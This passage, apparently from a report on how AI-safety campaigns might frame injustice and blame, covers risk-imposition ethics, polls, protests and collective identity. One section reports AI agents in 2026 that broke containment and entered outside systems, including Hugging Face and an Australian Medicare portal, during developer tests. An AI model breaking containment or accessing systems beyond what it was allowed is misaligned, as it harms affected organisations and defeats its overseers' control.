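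Rowe denies that a risk can be a harm. In one of his examples, Beth fires at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench. She believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The risk existed only in her mind, so it could not damage Adam's interests. In another example the chance is real, because Beth has wired a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, and it will fire if number 13 comes up. A guardian of Adam's interests who could predict perfectly that 13 won't come up would pay nothing to have the risk removed, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself did not harm Adam. Beth still wrongs Adam in both cases, but Rowe thinks the wrong is less serious because the risk does him no harm.

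Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe has the wrong idea of probability. On his view, the objective chance of an event is how strongly an ideal reasoner who knew all the relevant facts would expect it. That chance depends on the facts, so it can damage Adam's interest in safety even if he doesn't know about it. If a perfect predictor could rule out number 13, the chance was zero and Adam was never at risk.

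This doesn't help AI campaigners much, because nobody knows what an ideal reasoner would expect of superintelligence. If the facts already guarantee that the next model will be harmless, then on Stefánsson's account it poses no risk and has harmed nobody in this way. Campaigners can more safely say that developers are wronging people, because that depends on what the developers have reason to believe when they act. Similarly, Beth isn't excused if she discovers afterwards that the cartridge was a blank. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, appeals to developers' beliefs when he describes superintelligence as a technology that, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction".

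An injustice frame needs a wrong, which need not involve harm, so campaigners lose little by giving up the word "harm". Harm matters more in court, because tort law generally compensates people only for a loss. People who know about a risk may suffer fear, which is a harm whether or not the catastrophe happens, but in the case of AI, campaigners have often told them about the risk.

### Eighty million deaths, or 1 per cent each

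Suppose a company's plan has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

Eighty million deaths is roughly as many as the Second World War caused, but each individual can complain on her own behalf only of a 1 per cent chance of dying.

Which figure matters depends on whether different people's complaints can be added together. Many philosophers who defend individual rights think that an act has to be justifiable to each person separately. They would compare each person's 1 per cent risk with what the plan offers her. If new medicines from AI would cut a sick 70-year-old woman's chance of dying in the next ten years from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, she might sensibly accept a 1-point risk for a 10-point gain. A healthy ten-year-old girl in a rich country has well under a 1 per cent chance of dying in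 that time. She could reasonably refuse, because even a cure for everything would lower her risk over those ten years by less than the plan would raise it.

The answer also depends on when people judge the plan.

| When people judge | What each person can complain of | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gamble | A 1% chance of death | 8 billion people |
| Afterwards, if it went well | Past exposure to the risk | 8 billion people |
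| Afterwards, if it went badly | Her own death | Nobody |

Thomson thought that the actual facts determine what a person ought to have done, whether or not anyone could have known them. In one of her examples, she turns on her stove and by a freak accident causes her neighbour's death. She says she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. By the same reasoning, a developer that risked a catastrophe but killed no one could say that it had broken no duty not to kill.

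Judging ordinary accidents after they happen works tolerably well, because injured people can sue and the threat of a lawsuit makes others careful. Extinction would leave nobody who could sue, so a complaint about the risk of extinction can only have an effect if people make it beforehand.

### Why may people drive?

If imposing a risk on people without asking them is always wrong, then many ordinary activities are wrong. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving poses a larger risk. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or about one in 8,500, which adds up to a risk of nearly 1 per cent per person over eighty years. This is about the same as the risk in the imaginary AI plan. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that this problem seems to rule out a right against risk unless someone can say how large a risk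 has to be before it counts.

Setting a threshold leads to odd results. Someone could choose at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fire at the sleeping neighbour. The chance of killing him would be only one in 600,000, but it would still be an outrage. Smith also discusses a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a one-in-a-thousand risk, or in a river with a million people downstream. Each of those people would face a one-in-a-million risk, perhaps too small to count. Yet the chance of poisoning at least one of them is

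1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An AI developer couldn't use this loophole, because extinction would kill everyone together. Each person faces the full 1 per cent risk, no matter how many others face it too.

David McCarthy rejects the threshold and holds that every imposed risk infringes a right, though a good enough reason can justify it. Critics reply that rights must count for very little if a wish for toast can outweigh them. McCarthy also takes up Thomson's suggestion that the gunman is worse than the toast-maker because he intends to impose the risk. Developers could use this distinction in their own defence, since they don't want to endanger anyone. But Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays roulette with the 100,000 revolvers because someone has offered him a slice of toast to do it. He doesn't want to endanger his neighbour either, but that hardly makes his conduct better.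 Developers therefore have to base their defence on the benefits of AI, which are a much better reason than toast, rather than on their good intentions.

The difference between driving and AI is probably who bears the risk and who makes the rules. Drivers mostly endanger one another, and even people who don't drive get their groceries by road. A farmer in Malawi poses no comparable danger to an AI company in California, and nobody can promise her a share of the benefits. Oberdiek argues that even people outside a risky practice, such as Amish farmers who reject modern transport, gain from a general principle that allows activities with similar risks and benefits, so they could not reasonably reject it. An AI developer could argue that everyone similarly gains from letting people invent things, but hardly any other invention carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity.

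Pedestrians don't individually consent to the risks of traffic, but legislatures license drivers, set speed limits and punish drunk driving, and voters can replace the legislators. "Public buy-in" for superintelligence seems to mean similar democratic control. Requiring each individual's consent would let any one of eight billion people stop anything.

Collective approval, though, can still leave dissenters with a complaint, as it would if 60 per cent of a town voted to play Russian roulette on all its residents. The Statement also doesn't specify how much buy-in would be enough, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of Nigerians.

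### What the polls asked

The Institute published an American poll with the Statement. It found that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This goes further than the figures, since more than a fifth of respondents supported neither robust regulation nor unregulated development, and some of them may have been unsure. Aguirre's claim to have asked humanity rests on the same poll, which covered only one country.

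The 64 per cent in this poll wanted scientific agreement, which is the Statement's other condition, so the figure doesn't measure how many people think developers need the public's permission. The poll also doesn't show whether "nobody asked you" makes people angrier than "this could kill you". Trippenbach and colleagues did not include consent among the six themes they ranked. The summary of Engagious's focus groups mentions no script about consent to the risk, though one of the proposed measures would have given citizens more say over data centres.

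People can also protest against the danger without mentioning consent. PauseAI UK, which wants a pause in advanced AI development, led hundreds of people through London after the summer's incidents. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three of them, who talked about extinction, loss of control and an "insane race". None complained that they hadn't been consulted. Three marchers are too few to represent the movement, and people who expect to die may not feel they need another objection.

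### A niece who can't talk yet

Michaël Trazzi founded Stop The AI Race, a protest group that wants the United States and China to ban superintelligence by treaty. According to *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*, a French-language report on the news aggregator HeadTopics, he said at a rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that he feared someone would build an AI able to endanger all of humanity before his niece began to speak.

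A child has the same complaint as everyone else, and some further ones. Nobody could have asked Trazzi's niece for her consent, and she can't vote for a representative. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should not close off important options before the child is old enough to choose. Extinction would close off all of those options. A healthy child also has many years to lose and, as the example of the ten-year-old shows, little to gain from new medicines for some time.

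The best objection is that young children can't consent to anything, so the lack of consent can't be what makes the risk wrong. Parents drive their children to school without asking the children whether they accept the danger. The test for a young child must be whether a sensible guardian would take the risk on her behalf. An optimist about AI would say yes, because the child would have the most years to live in a world improved by AI. The two sides are then back to their original disagreement about how large the risk and the benefits are.

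A niece who can't talk also can't say whether she agrees with her uncle. The school strikers were old enough to speak for themselves.

### People who may never be born

Appeals to the unborn were common in the nuclear debate. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell called extinction a "second death", because it would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from being born. The Institute's announcement of the Statement doesn't mention future generations, and the closest it comes is Yoshua Bengio's reference to "our collective future".

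The unborn will have to live with our choices and have no say in them. But those choices also affect who is born, which complicates the claim that we wrong them, as Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Every person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large change in policy alters which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, it will have produced an entirely different population.

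Suppose companies rush to build AI, and by 2150 people live comfortable but powerless lives in a world that machines control. Maya, one of them, says the companies wronged her by not slowing down in 2026. But if they had slowed down, her great-grandparents would probably never have met, and she would not exist. Her life is worth living, so she can't say the rush left her worse off. Most people still feel the companies did something wrong, but it is hard to say whom they wronged. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

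Rahul Kumar replied in "Who Can Be Wronged?" (2003) that a person can be wronged without being left worse off. If the companies owed a duty of care to whoever would be alive in 2150, they failed in that duty to Maya, even though their failure is part of the reason she exists.

This reply works for a permanent loss of human control, in which people survive, but not for extinction. If humanity went extinct, Maya would never exist, so she would have no interests to damage and no options to lose. If failing to create people wronged them, a couple who stopped at two children would wrong the third they never had. Parfit believed that losing humanity's whole future would be terrible, and we can agree without believing that it would wrong the people who never lived. That loss may be an excellent reason to prevent extinction, but it does not provide a victim for an injustice frame.

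A living child's claim avoids both difficulties. Trazzi's niece already exists, so nothing a company decides tomorrow can replace her with somebody else. If AI kills her at ten, she will lose decades she would otherwise have had. The same will be true of children born in 2030 whenever a company decides to continue after their birth.

### Break-ins with nobody hurt

*Do not accept* states that in 2026, "AIs knowingly broke containment, guidelines, and even the law." During tests by AI developers, agents (AI systems that act on their own) got into the computer systems of outside organizations. The best known of these organizations was Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents also entered at least five Australian government websites, including a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports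 that the company has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

Nearly all the known victims were organizations. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Australia's prime minister: "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". If he was right, no patient lost anything. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had a legitimate complaint, but an agency can't suffer, and people look for suffering in a victim.

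The agency was in a similar position to the sleeping neighbour. The break-in happened in June, and OpenAI didn't tell the agency until September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, still called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon admitted that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. This suggests a company's conduct can anger people even when no individual has suffered, though Briskey spoke for a country whose government was itself a victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later examined the government's conduct too, using officials' emails and texts to trace delays and worries in Canberra.

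The main objection to presenting these organizations as victims is that they were not harmed by the catastrophe that campaigners warn about. OpenAI could compensate them all in full without reducing the risk of extinction. One of the London marchers made this distinction, saying that the most dangerous systems posed an extra risk, separate from his concerns about cyber security.

In the first large American poll published after the Medicare announcement, 64 per cent of respondents said AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. That majority included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and 70 per cent of people under 30 compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over. Neither Pointer nor the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say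 AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives an earlier result for the same question, so it is unclear what caused this unease or how many minds the incidents changed.

Two of the people quoted in the Los Angeles Times share an unease about AI, but only one of them has someone to blame. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and mentions *The Terminator*, but says "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, is frustrated with President Trump for letting AI companies "do whatever they want".

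The protests have stayed small. Around a hundred people came to Trazzi's rally in San Francisco, though his group announced others in about twenty cities. The London march drew hundreds, but more than 300 people had already marched there in February, months before the break-ins became public.

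## Who can be blamed for AI risk?

The science teacher in Utah blames President Trump for what AI companies do. Other people might blame the companies, the executives who run them, the competition between them, or the AI itself. These accusations lead to different demands, and some hardly lead to any.

Campaigners also face a dilemma Gamson described, because blaming an abstraction doesn't move people, but a convenient culprit may be the wrong one. In *Social Movements*, he warned that anger at the wrong people could end in frustration and even create new victims of injustice. Misdirected anger can also help those in power. If they can't persuade the public that nobody is to blame, they can direct its anger elsewhere, as some conservatives did when they claimed that the welfare programmes of the 1960s had caused the 1992 Los Angeles riots.

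Having a culprit seems to affect how people protest. Ketelaars found that demonstrators were more likely to repeat blame when it was aimed at a specific target. *Emotion and Blame in Collective Action* compares the Russian minorities in Kyrgyzstan and Latvia, and argues that Russians in Kyrgyzstan expressed their grievances amicably because they had no concrete target to blame. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

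### Accident, carelessness or intent

The political scientist Deborah Stone offered a way to sort accusations in an article on "causal stories" in Political Science Quarterly (1989). A causal story explains how a harm came about and implies who should answer for it. Stone asked whether anyone had guided the events and whether anyone had intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, part of an online textbook, lists the four types that result. The AI examples here are invented:

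| Type | What happened | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody guided events or intended the harm | AI advances like the weather, and one day a system goes wrong |
| Mechanical | Someone intended the harm, and something else carried it out | A terrorist orders an AI system to design a disease |
| Inadvertent | Someone acted on purpose but did not intend the harm | A company builds a powerful system for profit and loses control of it |
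| Intentional | Someone acted in order to cause the harm | A cult builds AI to wipe out humanity |

Few campaigners think that developers want to kill everyone, so most warnings about losing control of AI are inadvertent stories. But this type covers both carelessness and unforeseeable side effects, and people deserve much more blame for carelessness. AI companies can hardly claim that a catastrophe would be unforeseeable, because their own leaders have warned of one. Recklessness, which in law means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is probably the most fitting accusation.

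The textbook goes further and counts companies that put profit ahead of controlling pollution as intentional causes, because they knew they were doing harm. A campaigner could make the same argument against AI companies, but it would be weaker because an AI developer knows only that a catastrophe might happen, whereas a factory owner knows that smoke is reaching people's lungs.

### Executives and companies

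Blaming a named executive helps explain particular decisions, such as releasing a system early or keeping quiet about a break-in. People then naturally demand that the executive reverse the decision or resign. Journalists like such stories because they have characters and conflict. Gamson noticed that they often end with the removal of a "rotten apple", after which the public calms down and the institution carries on.

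Removing an executive can also be difficult. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had complained about his candour with directors rather than about extinction risk, but the episode showed how many other people wanted the company to continue under him.

Blaming the company also covers those people, and the company remains responsible when its chief executive leaves. Campaigners can demand that it stop training more powerful models, or prove that they are safe first. In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that they directed their protests at AI developers and did not call for government action. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's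 London offices.

It helps if the target can solve the problem. Ketelaars cites Debra Javeline's argument that workers protest so often because their employer can usually fix what is wrong. Google DeepMind could stop its own work, but it couldn't make OpenAI stop.

### "Somebody else would build it"

Competition explains why people who fear advanced AI might build it anyway, and why a cautious company might cut corners. But protesters can't target a competition, and each company can use the competition as an excuse, arguing that if it stopped, a rival would do the same work.

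The less the risk would fall if the company stopped, the better this excuse is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if two companies race and 6 per cent if only one does. Either company could cut the risk by 4 points by stopping, so the excuse fails. If a dozen other companies were ready to replace the one that stopped, the risk might fall only to 9.9 per cent, and the excuse would be much better.

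A company that considers itself careful can go further and argue that if it withdrew, a reckless rival would take the lead and the risk would rise to, say, 11 per cent. If so, the company protects everyone by racing. This could be true of one company, but every company has an incentive to believe it about itself.

American opponents of slavery faced a similar excuse. According to work that Ketelaars cites, moderate campaigners before the 1830s assumed that Southern slaveholders had inherited an evil system and would gradually abolish it. Abolitionists then began to call slavery a national sin and publicize its cruelty, presenting the inherited system as conduct that people had to answer for. They could also point to millions of living victims, which AI campaigners can't do.

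Blaming competition leads to a demand for an agreement or law that stops everyone together. In the two-company example, that would lower the risk by 8 points, twice as much as either company stopping alone would. Supporters of the Nuclear Freeze reasoned the same way, and they could address their demand to two governments.

### When the accused agree

Oil companies cast doubt on global warming, but the leaders of AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees. These statements make it much easier to show that the companies know about the danger, but harder to stay angry at them, because they agree with their critics that the danger is real.

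One explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings. Telling customers that a product might kill them is an odd way to sell it, and such warnings invite regulation. In February 2015, several months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A company that would lose its lead by slowing down alone also has an honest reason to want rules that bind its rivals.

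The other explanation is self-interest. Investors may be impressed by a technology that sounds powerful enough to end the world, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. A call for everyone to slow down can also hide the fact that the company making it could slow down now.

Transformer describes Leading the Future, a group of political funds launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose others. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. How people spend their money is usually better evidence of what they want than a signature is, but Brockman's support doesn't show that OpenAI's endorsement of the letter was insincere, because he doesn't speak for everyone at the company and he backed the funds long before it endorsed the letter.

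An executive can be both frightened and self-interested. Campaigners can judge companies by their actions without settling which motive is stronger. A company that takes its own warnings seriously should support a binding law when legislators are about to vote on it and accept delays that cost it money.

Felix De Simone, organising director at PauseAI US, objected in 2025 to some people in the AI safety community sorting companies into "good guys" and "bad guys". He told Transformer that all the leading developers were in the same race, and that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He has a point, because people who believe a company is good will be tempted to want it to win, which gives it a reason to race.

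But if campaigners treat every company as equally guilty, no company gains anything by behaving better. Campaigners also lose a useful argument, because one company's support for a rule makes it harder for a rival to call that rule impossible. PauseAI US could praise a company's particular decision without calling the company good.

### Governments that decline to act

If AI companies say they want regulation, campaigners can blame governments for not providing it. Blaming governments explains why the AI race is still legal and leads to a demand for laws or a treaty, which voters can press for even if they have no influence over the companies.

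Much of what governments have done wrong is failing to act, and people usually judge omissions less harshly than harmful acts. But governments have also acted in ways that can be criticized. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which included transparency requirements for developers, and the European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act.

News coverage may make people less likely to blame governments. Gamson describes experiments in which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed viewers different television reports on the same political issues. Viewers who saw reports about a particular case or event were less likely to hold public officials responsible for the problem than those who saw reports about general conditions and statistics. Broadcasters used the general reports far less often. A vivid story about one AI break-in might therefore give viewers a culprit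 while drawing their attention away from the officials who could prevent the next one.

A campaign that makes Trump its main villain also risks dividing the public by party. It may please Democrats but lose many of the Republicans who think AI is developing too fast. De Simone wants to avoid the polarization that happened over climate change "at all costs". Campaigners could instead criticize legislators from both parties for particular votes, though that requires a bill for them to vote on.

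### Are people less angry at a machine?

When an AI agent breaks into a website, people naturally say that the AI did it, which can make the break-in seem like an accident. Stone's examples of accidental causes included earthquakes, the weather and machines that run amok. A machine can't resign or pay compensation, and a demand to shut it down has to go to the people who run it.

Machines also seem to provoke less anger. Akay (2025), in *When AI Discriminates*, describes research by Bigman and colleagues in which participants read about hiring discrimination by either human recruiters or algorithms. They felt less moral outrage when an algorithm had discriminated, and thought the algorithm less prejudiced. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the organization responsible for an algorithm's discrimination. If that is generally true, a company can escape some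 of the blame for a decision by giving it to a machine.

Selen Akay's master's thesis at Sabancı University in Istanbul tested whether the type of culprit affects people's willingness to act. She gave 337 people in Turkey and 342 in the United States an invented news report about AI systems discriminating against women, people doing the same, or an unrelated subject. Participants then rated how threatening the AI systems, the people or an unrelated industry were to women. They also rated how likely they were to support women's equal treatment, for example by donating, protesting or signing a petition.

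| Average score out of 7 | AI discriminated | People discriminated | Unrelated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey: threat to women | 4.52 | 5.56 | 3.26 |
| Turkey: willingness to act | 5.76 | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| United States: threat to women | 5.01 | 5.50 | 3.97 |
| United States: willingness to act | 5.11 | 4.69 | 5.15 |

In both countries, people found human discriminators more threatening than AI, although they recognized discrimination by each about equally. But neither report had a detectable effect on willingness to act. In the United States, average willingness was lowest among those who read about human discriminators, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

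A human culprit may make a harm seem more threatening without leading people to act. The Turkish scores were already high, so a report had little room to raise them. Akay also measured threat rather than anger, and her human culprits were groups such as "industry experts". A report that named a company and described its managers' decisions might have had more effect.

### Making the people visible

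FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends showing that people are involved at every stage of AI, from choosing and cleaning the data to designing and testing the system and deciding how to use the results. The Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, found that the public tends to overlook this work and imagine AI acting alone. When people do blame someone, they usually blame an individual who misuses AI rather than the company that made it.

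The research included 8,255 people in the United States. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, the survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, and the last interviews took place in August 2024. In the final survey experiment, two messages about human involvement reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by 4.42 and 6.23 per cent, compared with people who read nothing. Only one of these reductions seems to have been statistically significant.

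This is weak evidence for an injustice frame. People had just read that AI doesn't work without humans, so the survey partly tested whether they had taken in the message. Both messages also began by defining AI as a process that finds patterns in data and has no human-like awareness, so the definition may have caused some of the change. Neither result shows whether anyone became angry.

Another comparison is closer to a test of blame. One message described AI as echoing society's biases, and a second added that powerful people have most of the control. Compared with a group that read nothing, belief that biased AI causes harm was 6.5 per cent higher among people who read the second message and 1.75 per cent higher among those who read the first. Mentioning who has power may have made the harm more believable, but the Institute did not compare the two messages directly.

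Campaigners on catastrophic risk can't adopt the whole strategy. The Institute wanted people to think about discrimination and other social effects, and considered it a success when its definition of AI made existential fears less prominent. Some participants who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. But just as a chess program can win without being conscious, an AI system can be dangerous without being conscious.

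An injustice frame is compatible with warnings of AI catastrophe. The frame requires people who are responsible, and the warnings seem to require a machine that acts independently, but people can be responsible for what such a machine does. If someone keeps a tiger in a suburban garden and it escapes, people still blame the owner, even though the tiger made its own decisions. Keeping a tiger there is reckless because it acts independently. A campaigner could say the same about a company that builds a system it can't reliably control, though the Institute did not test that message.

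### Threats against the people who are blamed

OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown in November 2025. According to Transformer, the authorities and company security had warned of a threat that they attributed to an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI also forbids its members from breaking the law.

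One alleged threat doesn't show that blaming AI companies leads to violence. But accusing someone of being about to kill everyone is unusually dangerous if people take it literally. Most people think a bystander may use force to stop a man playing Russian roulette on his neighbour, and someone might draw the same conclusion about an executive they believe is gambling with everyone's lives. The comparison fails because disarming the gunman ends the danger, while attacking an executive would be a serious crime against a person and would leave the company, its rivals and their models in place.

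Violence would also hurt the campaign. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that confrontational protest can help a movement by drawing attention to an issue, but that violence can tarnish the whole movement. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that even peaceful AI safety groups will suffer if the public associates them with people it considers cranks. Threats may also frighten the employees who are most useful to campaigners. Many researchers who worry about catastrophe work inside AI companies, and a threat to the offices could have endangered them too.

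Campaigners can reduce this danger while still avoiding abstractions by blaming a company or a government agency instead of a person. An accusation that a company released a system despite its own staff's warnings is specific enough to make people angry. It also leads to lawful demands, such as an independent investigation or a ban on further releases.

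## Who is the "we", and can it believe it will succeed?

A campaign that blames an AI company also has to tell people which side they are on. "Humanity" is the obvious answer, but it includes the company's own executives, engineers and investors.

### Can people identify with everyone?

Some people feel attached to humanity as a whole. In 2012 the psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues published a questionnaire that measures this attachment, partly by asking how often people say "we" about their community, their country and the whole world. People who identified more with all humanity cared more about human rights and were more willing to give to international relief. In 2011 Nancy Buchan and her colleagues asked people in six countries to divide money between themselves, a local fund and a global one. Those who identified more with the world gave more to the global fund, even after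 accounting for how much they expected others to give.

These are correlations, and they concern generosity. A donor to famine relief doesn't need an opponent, but a protester outside OpenAI does.

The "we" could be a movement rather than all of humanity. In the 2008 analysis by van Zomeren and colleagues, identifying with a movement predicted collective action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group it spoke for, though people may also come to identify with a movement because they have joined its protests. Campaigners may still do better by getting people to see themselves as opponents of the AI race than by getting them to identify more strongly with humanity. PauseAI US defines its members roughly this way. Felix De Simone told Transformer that it welcomes anyone worried about AI, for whatever reason, who agrees with its proposed solutions. The group's executive director,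 Holly Elmore, has said that its protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

### Machines, billionaires, parents and workers

Humans First, which the Contentious Politics of AI Network describes as a new AI safety movement, launched in early 2026. Its name separates people from machines, a distinction that is easy to understand but leaves AI executives on the human side.

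Blaming machines may also go with feeling helpless. *UK Compass*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, combined a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025 with focus groups. The researchers sorted 48 focus group participants by whether they still thought institutions could act on AI, then traced how each person's worries connected to their values. Participants who had given up on institutions tended to talk about ChatGPT, robots and machines "outrunning us", and then about dread, while those who thought action was possible tended to talk about the rich and powerful, and about an industry that writes its own rules. The researchers advise campaigners to name the people responsible before describing the harm. The advice is sensible, but the focus groups don't show that naming a different opponent would give anyone hope, because people who already feel helpless may be more inclined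 to talk about machines.

Setting citizens against technology companies gives the "we" a human opponent. *UK Compass* asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Nearly 64 per cent chose to rein in billionaires, including 90 per cent of Green voters and 55 per cent of Reform voters. The researchers say no other frame they tested united those two groups. But neither option, as they describe it, mentions AI, so the answers show that many people distrust billionaires but don't show whether they would join an AI campaign against them.

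A national "we" could work against campaigners who want AI development to stop, because mentioning a foreign rival can increase support for building AI at home. When researchers asked how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI, 53 per cent of respondents said it was very or extremely important. The share rose to 63 per cent when the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States".

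In the British survey, parents of children under 18 were no more worried about AI's threat to children than other adults were (38 per cent against 41), and they were more excited about AI in general. Parents seem a natural group to mobilize because focus groups in America reacted strongly to the deaths of teenagers, but a campaign in the name of parents might appeal just as much to people without young children.

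Workers have a clear opponent in their employer, but a campaign can still describe workers in a way that excludes many of them. *UK Compass* tested a message that opened with a patriotic picture of British workers and accused global corporations of wanting to replace them with AI. It did well in the survey, especially among the most alarmed respondents. But in later focus groups, five of nine professional, ethnically diverse participants rejected the opening. Farah, who works for Birmingham's council, said, "it's not a message that's been written for us. It's written about us." Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested dropping the flag and naming workers in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms.

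### What happens when a politician takes up the cause?

Political parties could offer a ready-made "we", but for a long time they mostly left AI alone. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what might happen if they took it up. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, in an experiment they had registered in advance. About 3,300 people read no statement. The rest read one of three statements about automation, AI and jobs by an invented politician:

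- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said that either could happen, and promised to do both.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether people would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. Among those who had read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

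| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential", but this was true of only two of the statements. The pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaigner would say, made more people want politicians to act but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. The margin of error was about 2.5 points, so the statement could have lowered willingness by nearly 2 points or raised it by a little over 3. Perhaps some readers felt less need to sign because the politician had just promised to protect workers, though the experiment didn't test this.

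In the United States, the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 5 points. The reductions in Germany and Italy were smaller and could have been due to chance. The differences between the countries could also have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that Americans are unusual.

The pessimistic statement did increase willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65, few of whom would have had a job to lose. Battiston and colleagues examined many subgroups, so this may be chance. But it fits Iyengar and Kinder's finding about unemployed television viewers.

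All these changes are in what people said they would do. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or about 3 per cent, did. The survey company allowed the link to the petitions only at the end of the questionnaire, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether any statement changed how many people signed.

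The paper is not yet peer-reviewed, and the statements concerned jobs rather than extinction. People also answered well before the AI break-ins of 2026. The paper is still useful evidence for campaigners, mostly as a warning that few people who promise to sign actually do.

### A race that has already started

People also need to believe they can affect the outcome. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined the metaphors in about 300,000 words on AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The speakers included political leaders, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and members of the public.

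Companies mostly spoke of a race. In Stone's analysis, this metaphor assumes that the race has already begun, so there is no point in asking whether to hold it, and that the prize is worth winning. It also assumes that rules exist to make the contest fair, not to call it off, which leaves the public with little to do but cheer for its own side.

Civil servants tended to speak of a journey, with a path and milestones. They rarely named the destination, so it would be hard to tell whether they were getting closer to it.

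Campaigners often spoke of war, which at least suggests that people should resist. But they disagreed about the enemy, with some blaming executives such as Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman and others blaming AI itself. They also seldom said what victory would look like. Stone thinks that listeners then look for an enemy who could plausibly wage a war, settle on a foreign state such as China, and want their own country's companies to win the AI race.

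That last step is a guess about listeners, because the study analysed what people said and not how anyone reacted. Stone supports it with a Stanford experiment in which about 500 people read reports about crime. Those whose report described crime as a beast tended to want more policing, while those whose report described it as a virus were more likely to want social reform. Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results.

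The British public doesn't seem to have picked up these metaphors. *UK Compass* used Stone's categories to sort people's own descriptions of AI. Journeys made up only about 2 per cent of the public's metaphors, compared with 19 per cent in a small sample of politicians, executives and other elites, and races hardly appeared. People mostly compared AI to a brain or a machine. People can still feel powerless without thinking of a race, as the truck driver in Minnesota did.

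Campaigners don't necessarily have to avoid the word "race". Stop The AI Race uses it in its name, but the name also implies that somebody could stop the race.

### Where do worried voters go?

In the same British survey, 85 per cent of people wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80 per cent did not trust the government to control it. A campaign for such laws therefore asks most people to rely on an institution they do not trust to control AI.

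The researchers found that people leaving the Labour Party were more worried about AI than those staying, and that many were moving to the Greens or to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. They attribute the split to trust, with worried people choosing the Greens if they still think the state can act and Reform if they don't.

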